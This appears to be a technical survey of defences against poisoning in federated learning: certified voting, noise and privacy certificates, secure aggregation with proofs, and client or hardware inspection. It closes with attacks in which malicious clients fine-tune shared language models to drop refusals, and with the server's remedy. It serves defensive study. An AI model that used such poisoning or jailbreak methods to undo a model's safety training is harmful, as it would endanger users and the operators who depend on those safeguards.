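Unlike the theorems about robust aggregation, a certificate applies to the prediction itself, so it also covers targeted attacks. A certified prediction can still be wrong, since the proof only compares training with and without attackers.

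### Voting over groups of clients

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) proposed training many models, each on a small group of clients, and combining their predictions on each input by vote. A malicious client can corrupt only the models of the groups it belongs to. The method draws the groups at random, so they overlap. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version with disjoint groups, which is easier to analyse.

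In the disjoint version, the server assigns each client to one of $N$ groups by a hash of its user ID (a fixed scrambling that spreads IDs evenly). It trains one model per group with FedAvg or any other rule, and it fixes the random choices in training so that a group without attackers always produces the same model. Let $n_y$ be the number of models that predict the winning label $y$, and $n_z$ the number that predict the runner-up $z$. In the worst case, each attacker sits in a different group and turns a vote for $y$ into a vote for $z$. With $m$ attackers, $y$ keeps at least $n_y - m$ votes and $z$ has at most $n_z + m$, so $y$ still wins if

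$$n_y - m > n_z + m, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m < \frac{n_y - n_z}{2}.$$

Suppose 100 groups vote 70 to 20 for $y$ over $z$, with the other ten votes spread over other labels. With 24 attackers, the result is at worst 46 to 44. With 25, it can be 45 to 45. FLCert breaks ties by picking the lower-numbered label, so the certified level is 25 if that label is $y$ and 24 if it is $z$. With 26 attackers, the result can be 44 to 46.

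The server can use the same calculation when an attack may already have happened. If the vote is 70 to 20 and at most 24 clients are malicious, removing their influence would change at most 24 votes, so the system would have given the same answer without them.

The proof counts any group with an attacker as compromised, even if its aggregation rule resists the attack. A better rule can therefore raise certified accuracy only by making the honest groups' models more accurate. In a test with 200 groups on MNIST, certified accuracy was similar with FedAvg, the median and the trimmed mean, and lower with Krum, which uses only one client's update in each round. FLTrust did best when there were few attackers because the server's 100 clean examples improved every group's model.

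The method also requires each phone to keep the same ID. A phone that could rejoin under a new ID might enter several groups and would then count as several attackers.

### Random groups and their ceiling

When the groups overlap, one attacker can spoil many models. If $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious and each group has $k$ clients, the share of all possible groups that contain an attacker is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

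The winning label is safe if its lead, as a share of the votes, is more than twice the share of groups that contain an attacker. With 1,000 clients, groups of ten and 20 attackers, about 18 per cent of groups contain an attacker, so the lead must exceed about 37 percentage points.

There are more than $10^{23}$ such groups, so Cao and colleagues trained 500 models, each on a randomly drawn group, and used a statistical lower bound on the winning label's true share of the vote. The certificates therefore hold only with high probability. In their experiments, the chance that at least one certificate in the test set was wrong was at most 0.1 per cent.

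They report that certified accuracy on MNIST fell to zero at 61 malicious clients, which follows from the formula. Even when all 500 models agree, the statistical bound shows only that at least 96.8 per cent of all possible groups would agree, which is enough to certify against 60 attackers but not 61. Training a model on every possible group would raise this limit only to 66. Their other dataset, HAR, contains phone sensor readings from 30 people, each acting as one client, and the task is to recognise activities such as walking or sitting. With groups of two there are only 435 possible groups, so they trained a model on each. Certified accuracy reached zero at nine attackers, because more than half of the groups then contain at least one attacker.

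Random groups fail when the server trains too few models. With 15 models on HAR, even a unanimous vote shows only that about 37 per cent of all possible groups would agree, which is not a majority, so FLCert's random version could not certify predictions against even one attacker. With many models, random groups can tolerate more attackers than disjoint ones, because several attackers often land in the same group. For 500 groups of two among 1,000 clients, the maximum number of attackers tolerated is about 270 with random groups and 250 with disjoint ones.

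### Certified accuracy and what it costs

The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST with 1,000 clients and 500 models. In the uneven divisions, either half or nine tenths of each digit's images went to one tenth of the clients.

| Groups | Division of data | Malicious clients | Certified accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ten clients each | even | 20 | 88 |
| Random, ten clients each | uneven (nine tenths) | 10 | 83 |
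| Disjoint, two clients on average | even | 100 | 81 |
| Disjoint, two clients on average | uneven (half) | 100 | 74 |

A single FedAvg model has a certified accuracy of zero if even one client is malicious, because that client can move the mean anywhere. In 2021, nobody knew whether single models trained with Krum or the median had certified accuracy above zero.

Certified accuracy was similar against backdoors and untargeted attacks. An honest group's model was not trained on the attacker's trigger, so it usually ignores a small pattern in the corner of an image. A certificate does not help against optimised triggers that fool even an unpoisoned model, because it can only preserve the answer that honest training would have given.

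The main drawback is lower accuracy when there is no attack, because each model learns from little data. In the MNIST experiments, a group of two clients has about 120 images. Hashing also makes the groups uneven in size. When they average two clients, about one group in seven is empty by chance. Using more groups lets the defence tolerate more attackers but makes every model worse. When Cao and colleagues ran known attacks on MNIST, a single model was at least as good as FLCert with few attackers, but FLCert was better with many.

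Clients need not train more often under FLCert than they would for a single model. If a single model takes 1,000 rounds and a tenth of the clients take part in each, a client trains 100 times on average. When each FLCert client also trained 100 times, all for its own group's model, certified accuracy with 100 attackers was 73 per cent, one point below the best result from longer training.

Prediction takes more memory and computation because the user has to store and run all 500 models. For a small image network with 1.6 million weights, that is 800 million weights, or about 3.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. Cao and colleagues consider this manageable, since the models can run in parallel and compression would make them smaller. For a language model with seven billion weights, 500 models would have 3.5 trillion weights in total.

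### Certifying one model with noise

Experiments had already shown that clipping and noise weaken backdoors, but there was no proof. *CRFL* gives one for a particular attack and trains only one model. After each round, the server clips the length of the whole model, rather than of each update, to a bound $\rho_t$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and predicts by majority vote. If a backdoor has moved the model only slightly, the noisy copies of the poisoned model are so similar to those of the clean model that a prediction with a clear majority must be the same for both.

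The attack consists of model replacement in a single round, and the certificate limits the size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ of the change that the attackers make to each poisoned example. For $R$ attackers with the same settings, the theorem covers every change smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{R\,L\,p\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,s}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2\prod_t \left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma) - 1\right)}}.$$

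Here $p$ is an attacker's weight in the mean, $\gamma$ his scaling factor, $\tau$ his number of training steps, $\eta$ his learning rate and $s$ the share of his examples that he poisons. $L$ bounds how much the gradient can change when an example changes, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the two leading labels, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product runs over the rounds after the attack.

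Doubling the number of attackers or the scaling factor halves the size covered. With the paper's MNIST settings (one attacker among 20 clients, $\gamma = 10$, $\sigma = 0.01$) and a vote of 70 to 10 per cent, the formula gives a size of about 1.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, and turning a three-by-three square of black pixels white is a change of size 3. Even a unanimous vote of the 1,000 copies would cover a change of only about 2.

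In theory, each honest round after the attack makes the product smaller and the certificate stronger. In the experiments, however, the bound $\rho_t$ was at least 200 times $\sigma$, so every factor was practically 1 and extra rounds did not increase the largest change the certificate covered. A factor would fall to 0.95 only if $\rho_t$ were about twice $\sigma$. For a linear classifier of MNIST digits, which has about 7,850 weights, the noise vector would then be about 45 times as long as the weight vector.

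The proof assumes a convex loss, which excludes ordinary neural networks, and the experiments used linear classifiers with 20 to 50 clients. More noise let the certificate cover larger changes but lowered accuracy. Replacing FedAvg with RFA, the approximate geometric median, helped greatly because it gave the scaled updates very little weight. The experiments took the value of $L$ from a lemma for examples whose labels stay the same, although the attackers changed labels. The certified sizes therefore account for the trigger pattern but not the false labels.

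A more basic weakness is that the attacker chooses $\gamma$, $s$ and $\lVert\delta\rVert$. Cao and colleagues therefore put CRFL's certified accuracy at zero if even one client can behave arbitrarily. This zero follows from the theorem's assumptions and does not mean that an attack always succeeds. In practice, however, *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that adding enough noise to stop the F3BA attack in most rounds reduced main-task accuracy by nearly half compared with plain FedAvg.

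### Certificates from differential privacy

Client-level differential privacy guarantees that changing one client's data can raise the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small constant $\delta$. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) turned this guarantee into a certificate of robustness to poisoning. The certificate holds whatever update a malicious client sends, because the server itself clips the updates and adds the noise.

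Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the average confidence in the two leading labels over all the random choices in training. Changing $k$ clients can divide $F_A$ by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply $F_B$ by at most the same factor, if $\delta$ is ignored. The leading label therefore stays ahead as long as $e^{2k\varepsilon} < F_A/F_B$. With $\delta$ included, the certificate holds for every $k$ below

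$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^\varepsilon - 1) + \delta}{F_B(e^\varepsilon - 1) + \delta}.$$

Stronger privacy means a smaller $\varepsilon$, which raises $K$ if the confidences stay the same. But it also requires more noise, which makes the model less confident, so $K$ is largest at some intermediate value. In a test with 200 clients and only two digits, 0 and 1, the best value was $\varepsilon \approx 0.63$. Accuracy without attackers was 97 per cent, and the certificates reached about four malicious clients, or two per cent. The formula, with the experiment's $\delta = 0.0029$, shows how quickly this number drops when the model is less sure:

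| Confidence in the two labels | $K$ | Attackers certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.7 | 0 |

These certificates apply to an average over many possible models. Xie and colleagues estimated that average by training 1,000 models for each setting. Training each model involves all the clients, whereas a client in FLCert trains only its own group's model. Using all 1,000 models also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the privacy losses from the training runs add up.

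Xie and colleagues also proved a limit on the attack's overall effect. If the attacker's expected loss on his chosen inputs is $J$ without an attack, $k$ malicious clients cannot lower it much below $e^{-k\varepsilon}J$. For three malicious clients and $\varepsilon = 0.63$, that limit is about 15 per cent of $J$. Stronger privacy always improves the limit, but a backdoor may still work when the loss is 15 per cent of $J$.

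### Large populations and rare inputs

Certificates prove that some targeted attacks must fail, and they can hold against a realistic number of attackers. Wang and colleagues' edge-case attacks needed one or two clients among 200, and voting can tolerate more than that on inputs with a clear majority.

However, a defence that splits clients into disjoint groups and trains one model per group can never tolerate more attackers than half the number of groups, no matter how many clients there are. With 500 groups on a dataset of 80,000 Reddit users, the limit is 250 attackers, or 0.3 per cent of users. If one in a thousand of ten million phones is malicious, the server needs at least 20,000 groups of 500 phones, and a user needs answers from 20,000 models for each prediction.

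Certificates also do not resolve the case of the clerk whose handwritten 1s look like 7s. Suppose he belongs to one of 100 groups, and the other 99 models classify his symbol as a 7, so the vote is 99 to 1. The certificate then protects the answer 7 against at least 48 attackers, even if the clerk is honest and the symbol is a 1.

The models may disagree on other rare inputs because few groups have seen anything similar. Suppose 95 of 100 groups recognise an ordinary 7 and three take it for a 1, but they split 48 to 40 on a 7 in an old script. The ordinary digit is safe from at least 45 attackers and the old one from only three or four, so an edge-case attacker would choose the old one.

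A high certified accuracy does not rule this out. If it is 81 per cent, the other 19 per cent of inputs are either already misclassified or lack a certificate for that number of attackers, and they could include every input that an edge-case attacker targets. *CRFL* suggests that its method might extend to edge cases by treating the whole image as the attacker's change. But changing only 100 pixels from black to white gives a change of size 10, far more than the 1.3 calculated above.

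The experiments with uneven data offer indirect evidence about rare inputs. Certified accuracy with random groups fell when nine tenths of each digit's images, instead of half, went to a tenth of the clients. Xie and colleagues could certify predictions against fewer attackers when the clients' data differed more, because the models were less confident. Neither experiment isolates the inputs that only a few clients hold.

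## Attackers and hidden updates in deployed systems (2022–2026)

The protection a federated system needs depends on how many clients an attacker can control. Studies of untargeted poisoning usually assume the attacker controls at least a fifth. *Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two Google researchers, argues that this is unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to have a quarter of its clients.

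### How many phones an attacker could control

An attacker who wants to choose his clients' updates has to take over the devices. He could buy phones for about $25 each and break their protections, rent access to a network of hijacked devices, or build one through a popular app with a security hole. He would then have to stay hidden from malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Someone with that access could earn money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach more than ten per cent of clients, but could probably control the server too. Robust aggregation does not protect against a dishonest server.

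*Back to the Drawing Board* concludes from such considerations that an attacker can plausibly poison the data on up to 0.1 per cent of clients, or directly choose the updates of up to 0.01 per cent. For a billion phones, these limits are a million and 100,000 phones respectively. They come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not from measurements of real attacks. At $25 each, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, which a government could easily pay. The limits also assume that the operator blocks Sybil attacks, because an attacker who could register false clients would not need to buy phones.

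According to the paper, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use in 2021, at companies such as Google, Apple, IBM and the Chinese bank WeBank.

### Untargeted poisoning by a very small share of clients

The experiments used two image datasets and Purchase, a set of shopping records divided into 100 classes. The data poisoner trained on large amounts of falsely labelled data. The model poisoner trained the model to make more errors and multiplied the resulting update by a very large factor. The table shows percentage accuracy under plain averaging.

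| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1 per cent of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01 per cent of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

*Back to the Drawing Board* concludes that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but the last column does not fit that conclusion well. The paper calls a drop from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent significant for a commercial service, and two of the three losses from model poisoning are larger than that. Its figures for FEMNIST also conflict. The table shows losses of ten points from model poisoning and two from data poisoning, while a later passage in the paper gives about two and five.

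Plain averaging survived mainly because most rounds had no malicious client. With 0.01 per cent of clients malicious and 50 clients per round, an attacker appears in about one FEMNIST round in 200, or two or three times in the 500 rounds of training. On CIFAR-10, 0.01 per cent of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the figure presumably stands for an attacker who is present only some of the time. The paper scores each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so if a scaled update ruins the model in round 300, the score still reflects the best earlier model. This scoring is reasonable for an operator who notices the damage and goes back to an earlier version.

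This protection shrinks as rounds get larger. A production system may pick up to 5,000 clients per round, and if 0.01 per cent of them were malicious, about 39 per cent of rounds would contain at least one. A single scaled update can ruin a plain mean, so such a system would rarely run for more than a few rounds before its model was ruined. The paper acknowledges that picking more clients strengthens this attack.

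The results for simple defences are much more convincing. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack within the two limits lowered accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three datasets. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with model poisoners making up 0.1 per cent of clients, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with clipping.

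Clipping also takes much less computation. For a round of 5,000 clients, Multi-Krum computes about 12.5 million distances between updates, while clipping computes only the length of each of the 5,000 updates. Some of the stronger defences greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, plain averaging, clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6 per cent, compared with 81.1 for Bulyan, 74.2 for Cao and colleagues' vote over groups, 64.1 for *CRFL* and 46.9 for Krum.

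An operator can also defend against data poisoning by limiting how many examples each client trains on. The training software on the phone can enforce this limit because a data poisoner doesn't alter it. In these tests, FEMNIST clients had about 20 examples on average. Data poisoning had a negligible effect on both image datasets when at most one per cent of clients were malicious, even if each attacker used 1,000 times the average amount of data.

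### Rare inputs and small groups

All of this concerns overall accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* did not test targeted attacks, but according to its appendix, simple label flipping, which barely affects overall accuracy, can plant a backdoor despite the best defences. Even a small share of attackers can plant one. Wang and colleagues' edge-case attackers still succeeded when they took part in only one round in a hundred, if training continued long enough. With 10 to 30 clients per round, that is 0.03 to 0.1 per cent of all participants, which is within the limit for data poisoning.

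Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, accepted the paper's conclusions about untargeted attacks and studied targeted ones. To find out why Sun and colleagues had found clipping effective and Wang and colleagues had not, they tested common targets (ordinary handwritten 7s and green cars) and rare ones (European-style 7s and Southwest planes) under the same conditions. The server clipped updates to 1.5 times the median length in each round. A malicious client that took part only once failed with both kinds of target.

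A malicious client also failed with common targets when it took part in every round, among 30 clients for handwriting and 40 for CIFAR-10, and its success rate stayed below 10 per cent throughout training. With rare targets, the rate reached 50 per cent after 75 rounds on handwriting and after 500 on CIFAR-10. Adding a small pixel pattern to the common images made them behave like rare ones, and raised the success rate by more than 85 percentage points on handwriting and 25 on CIFAR-10. This supports the explanation that honest clients' data, not just the clipping bound, had stopped the earlier attacks.

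Clipping also failed with common targets when the attacker had enough clients. On handwriting data, the attack almost never succeeded with two malicious clients among the 30, but succeeded more than half the time with eight. On CIFAR-10, it needed about half the clients in the round.

Lycklama and colleagues consider the sustained attack unlikely on phones, because the attacker would have to control more than one per cent of all clients to be picked that regularly. A hospital in a group of ten takes part in every round, and its share of the mean is three or four times that of the single attacker in these tests. The reassuring results for phones therefore don't apply to such a hospital.

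For groups of institutions, *Back to the Drawing Board* tested only data poisoning by some of the patients or customers whose records the institutions hold. The poisoning had no effect, whether the false records were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. The paper dismisses model poisoning without an experiment, on the grounds that institutions sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and would risk criminal liability. These are good reasons to expect few attacks, but they don't show how much damage one attack would do.

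### Secure aggregation by masks that cancel

Clipping works only if the server can check the length of each update, and in many systems the server is not supposed to see individual updates, because researchers have reconstructed private training data from the gradients that clients send. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. Bonawitz and colleagues introduced the usual protocol for federated learning in 2017. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum.

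Suppose clients A, B and C have updates 5, 3 and 4, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of any result. A and B agree on the mask 27, A and C on 61, and B and C on 48.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +27, +61 | 93 |
| B | 3 | −27, +48 | 24 |
| C | 4 | −61, −48 | 95 |

C's total is −105, which becomes 95 after adding 200. The server adds 93, 24 and 95 to get 212, keeps the last two digits, and has 12, the correct sum. It learns nothing else, since each number it received could hide any update from 0 to 99. In a real system, the clients use a separate mask for every weight and generate the masks from a shared key. If a phone drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so the server recovers the missing ones with the help of the remaining clients.

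The same secrecy protects a malicious client. If A wants to contribute 50 instead of 5, it sends 38 instead of 93, and the sum becomes 57. The server cannot tell from either number how large A's update is.

The masks also make Krum and the median useless. A's and B's updates differ by 2, but their masked numbers differ by 69, and masking changes the median from 4 to 93. FoolsGold, FLAME and the other filters that compare updates fail for the same reason. In principle, the clients and the server could run such a rule inside a general cryptographic computation that keeps all inputs secret, but Lycklama and colleagues judge this far too resource-intensive for models of realistic size. RFA still works if clients follow its protocol honestly, because it needs only sums.

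### Proving that a hidden update is short

In RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, each client proves that its hidden update respects the clipping bound. For every entry $w$ of its update, it sends a commitment, a number that fixes the entry without revealing it:

$$c = g^{w}h^{r},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is the client's mask. Multiplying the commitments of all clients gives

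$$\prod_i g^{w_i}h^{r_i} = g^{\sum_i w_i}\,h^{\sum_i r_i}.$$

At the end of the protocol, the server obtains the sum of the masks and uses it to remove the second factor and find the sum of the updates. This sum is an exponent, which is normally infeasible to recover, but it is small enough to find quickly. The client also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. If the proof fails, the server discards that client's update.

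The simplest statement for a client to prove is that no entry in its update exceeds a bound. Limiting the length of the whole update is harder, because the client has to prove that the sum of the squared entries is small, and the arithmetic wraps around. If the arithmetic kept only the last two digits, for example, an entry of 10 would have the square 100, which would count as 0. The client therefore also has to prove that every entry is small.

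The server also has to choose the bound without seeing the lengths of the updates. Clients can report their own lengths, which reveal little about anyone's data, and the server can use the median of the reports. A minority of false reports cannot move the median far.

To produce all these proofs for a model with 262,000 weights, a client needed 157 seconds on a computer with 16 processor cores and 514 seconds on one with two. It uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without protection, and the server took about 20 seconds to check each client. Time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of weights, so for the small image network of 1.6 million weights mentioned earlier, the two-core computer would need more than 50 minutes per round and would upload about 460 megabytes.

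Lycklama and colleagues found two ways to reduce the overhead. When the limit is on an update's length, clients can train a compressed version of the model with fewer numbers. When the limit is on single entries, the server can check a random selection of them, which it chooses after the clients commit to their updates. If at least 0.5 per cent of the entries are too large, checking about 3,700 random entries misses the violation with a probability of about $10^{-8}$, since $0.995^{3{,}700} \approx 10^{-8}$. An attack that changes only a few weights could escape this check.

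The table gives the time per round in seconds with 48 clients. The figures with an asterisk are extrapolations.

| Task | Weights | Secure aggregation only | Length limit | Length limit, compressed | Entry limit, random check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19,000 | 2 | 131 | 26 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 62,000 | 2 | 280 | 53 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 273,000 | 21 | 2,250* | 208 | 131 |
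| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 | 5,623* | – | 1,114 |

The text model had the smallest relative increase, a factor of 1.3, mainly because training it was already slow. Random checks saved computing time but no bandwidth, and clients still sent 24 to 25 times as much data as with secure aggregation alone. With the length limit, they sent 36 to 37 times as much without compression and 5 to 10 times as much with it, but compression lowered accuracy on the larger CIFAR-10 network from 85 to 82 per cent.

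The operator could avoid most of this overhead by splitting each update between two servers that do not share what they receive. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers.

### Letting clients verify each other's proofs

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) supports a wider range of checks. The server can publish any test made up of additions and multiplications on a single update, such as a length limit or a comparison with a public reference. It cannot run Krum this way, because Krum compares different clients' private updates.

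Each client splits its update into shares and gives one to each of the other clients. To hide 5, a client could choose a random line that starts at 5, say $5 + 2x$, and hand out its values at $x = 1, 2, 3$, which are 7, 9 and 11. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the 5, but one share reveals nothing. If another client hides 3 with the line $3 + 4x$, its shares are 7, 11 and 15. Each recipient adds the two shares it holds, which gives 14, 20 and 26. These sums lie on the line $8 + 6x$, so the server can recover the total, 8, without learning the 5 or the 3. The clients split the proofs in the same way and verify them together under the server's supervision.

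Malicious clients may return false shares. If enough shares are correct, the server can identify the false ones because they do not lie on the curve. If up to $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious, the system uses curves that take $m + 1$ shares to reconstruct, so the attackers cannot combine their shares to read an honest update. Correcting $m$ false shares then requires $2m < n - m$, or $3m < n$. The full theorem is slightly stricter and allows at most 32 malicious clients among 100.

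EIFFeL removes invalid updates and continues with the rest. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues stress this because a system that could only detect an invalid update would have to abandon the round, so one malicious client could stop training. RoFL can discard an update with a bad proof, but it still has part of this problem, because the server has to drop the round and start again with other clients if the masks do not add up correctly.

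With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, EIFFeL trained an MNIST model in 2.4 seconds per round and matched the accuracy of training without attackers. However, the speed tests by default used updates of only 1,000 numbers, far fewer than in RoFL's smallest model. Running time grows in proportion to the size of the update and roughly with the square of the number of clients. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues handle larger models by first projecting the updates onto fewer dimensions.

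A valid proof shows only that an update passed the published test. Slow backdoors on rare inputs that get past ordinary clipping would also get past both systems, because every update they need is short enough to pass the test.

### Asking clients to test the shared model

The server can leave the updates hidden and have only the resulting model tested. In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence in which randomly chosen clients test each new shared model on their own data. They compare its errors in each class with those of recent models and vote against it if the errors have changed more than expected. If enough clients object, the server keeps the previous model. The method requires no change to secure aggregation, and the clients together have far more varied test data than the server.

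Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe against model replacement on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, with no backdoor examples among the voters' data. It detected up to 100 per cent of the attacks and raised false alarms in fewer than five per cent of cases. It also did well against attackers who first checked their poisoned models on their own data, because they could not know how the models would behave on everyone else's data.

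Malicious clients can also vote. Suppose four of the ten voters are malicious and five objections are enough to reject a model. The four attackers cannot block a good model alone, but rejecting a poisoned one requires five of the six honest voters to notice something wrong. Some may miss a backdoor because it may affect only one or two classes, and they may have very few examples of those classes.

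Model replacement is also the easiest attack for this defence to detect, because it changes the whole model at once. A slow attack under a clipping bound changes much less per round. A voter with only ten test images of a class cannot measure small changes, because one additional error raises the error rate for that class by ten percentage points. Rejecting a model also discards every honest client's work from that round, since the server does not know whose update caused the problem.

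### Inspection inside protected hardware

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) lets clients inspect individual models without revealing them. It uses trusted execution environments, areas of a processor whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read. Another computer can verify which program is running in such an area before sending it any data. Each client trains its model and sends it to the protected areas on other clients' machines, where a fixed program tests it on local data without showing it to the machines' owners. The server combines the updates inside a protected area of its own.

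The program examines the outputs of the network's inner layers as well as its final answers. Rieger and colleagues reason that an attacker can keep the answers on ordinary inputs unchanged, but has to alter some inner neurons to make the trigger work. The program repeatedly removes models whose inner layers behave differently from the others, then sends its results to the server. The server groups similar reports to limit the influence of false ones. This works only if fewer than half the clients are malicious.

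In many tests on CIFAR-10, MNIST and other data, CrowdGuard caught every poisoned model and rejected no honest one, including when clients' data differed and when attackers knew the defence. These results come from the developers' own tests, and other filters, such as FLAME and DeepSight, did poorly on CIFAR-10 when Dao and colleagues tested them independently. Better inspection also can't help when an honest client and an attacker hold identical data, unless one of the inspecting clients has examples that show which labels are right.

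Checking 20 models took a client 29.5 seconds on average. The client also has to download them, about 128 megabytes per round for a network with 1.6 million weights at four bytes each. Rieger and colleagues were adding the system to OpenFL, a software framework for federated learning. They designed the system mainly for institutions, whose machines are more likely to have the necessary processors, so it suits the hospitals and banks for which *Back to the Drawing Board* considered model poisoning too unlikely to test.

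## Poisoning in the shared fine-tuning of language models (2024–2026)

Hospitals and banks can also use federated learning to adapt a language model to their work. They start from a model that a developer has trained on general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, so researchers call the method federated instruction tuning.

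### Training small added matrices

A language model with seven billion weights is too large to send back and forth in every round. The clients therefore leave its weights fixed and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Where the original model has a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the adapted model uses

$$W + AB^\top,$$

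where $A$ has $m$ rows, $B$ has $n$ rows, and both have only $k$ columns. The clients train $k(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $k = 8$, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, used an adapter of 40 million weights for Llama 2, a model from Meta with about 6.7 billion. At four bytes per weight, a client uploads 160 megabytes per round instead of 27 gigabytes.

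The rest of the round is the same as in FedAvg, with the adapter in place of the full model.

An adapter of this size is still much larger than the image networks in many earlier experiments. At the speed that Lycklama and colleagues measured on a computer with 16 cores, a client would need more than six hours per round to prove that an update of 40 million weights is short. The split into two matrices also creates a new weakness. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) points out that if a server checks $A$ and $B$ separately, two acceptable changes can still have a harmful product. For example, if one number in each matrix rises from 1 to 1.5, the product of the two numbers rises from 1 to 2.25.

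### What the defender can measure

Errors are harder to count in a language model than in an image classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, because a language model writes free text and many different answers may be acceptable. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) measured safety by searching answers for set phrases, asking a second language model to judge them, and scoring them with a model trained to predict human ratings. These measures can disagree. For one model trained without attackers, 82.9 per cent of answers to harmful requests passed the phrase search, but only 66.2 per cent passed the judge.

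Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a malicious client can try to undo this by training on examples in which the model complies. This is targeted poisoning, since the model remains just as helpful with ordinary requests, but it requires no trigger. It is also easier to check for than an edge-case backdoor, because the server's operator knows the correct response. The operator cannot tell whether the clerk's unusual 1s are really mislabelled 7s, but can write harmful requests and check that the model refuses them. This check would miss an attack that makes the model comply only when a secret trigger is present.

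### Three malicious clients among ten

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with ten clients, three of them malicious. The server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds. The malicious clients poisoned their training data with harmful examples. The table shows results for one set of honest data and one attack. The safety columns give the percentage of answers that passed, and helpfulness is scored out of 10.

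| Aggregation | Safety, phrase search | Safety, judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 82.9 | 66.2 | 4.19 |
| FedAvg | 49.8 | 26.0 | 4.14 |
| Median | 48.7 | 23.9 | 3.88 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.0 | 26.4 | 4.20 |
| Krum | 55.4 | 27.9 | 4.16 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 56.0 | 25.4 | 4.00 |
| FoolsGold | 46.9 | 25.0 | 3.95 |
| FedAvg, then the server's remedy | 77.3 | 84.2 | 4.23 |

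A sixth existing rule did no better. With other honest data and another source of harmful examples, the judge's score fell even further, in one case from 43 to 6 per cent. Ye and colleagues state that existing defences improved safety by at most four points, but their tables include larger gains. Krum once raised the judge's score by 5.4 points. Divide-and-conquer once raised the phrase-search score by 15 points, but only to 46 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without an attack.

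They attribute the failure to the similarity between honest and malicious training. An honest client trains the model to answer ordinary questions directly and in detail, and a malicious client trains it to answer harmful ones the same way. In a separate run with four malicious clients among ten, the updates formed no visible groups when compared for similarity, and Krum gave two honest clients zero weight.

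However, the main test put the robust rules at a disadvantage. When three of ten clients are malicious and the server picks three at random each round, attackers form a majority of those picked in about 18 per cent of rounds. No rule that relies on an honest majority can work in those rounds. Krum's condition, $2f + 2 < n$, does not allow even one attacker among three updates.

The remedy is applied after the last round and does not change the clients' updates. The server fine-tunes the combined adapter on 1,000 examples of its own, which include both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones. In the table's results, another language model wrote these examples. The judge's score reached only 44.2 per cent when the server took them from an existing collection, and 72.9 per cent when the poisoned model wrote them. With 50 and 100 clients, 30 per cent of them malicious,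 the attack reduced the score from about 55 to about 10 per cent, and the remedy raised it above 80. The remedy does not require identifying the malicious clients, but whoever runs the server has to know which behaviour to repair. Ye and colleagues did not test it against an attack with a secret trigger.

### Honest clients who work on different subjects

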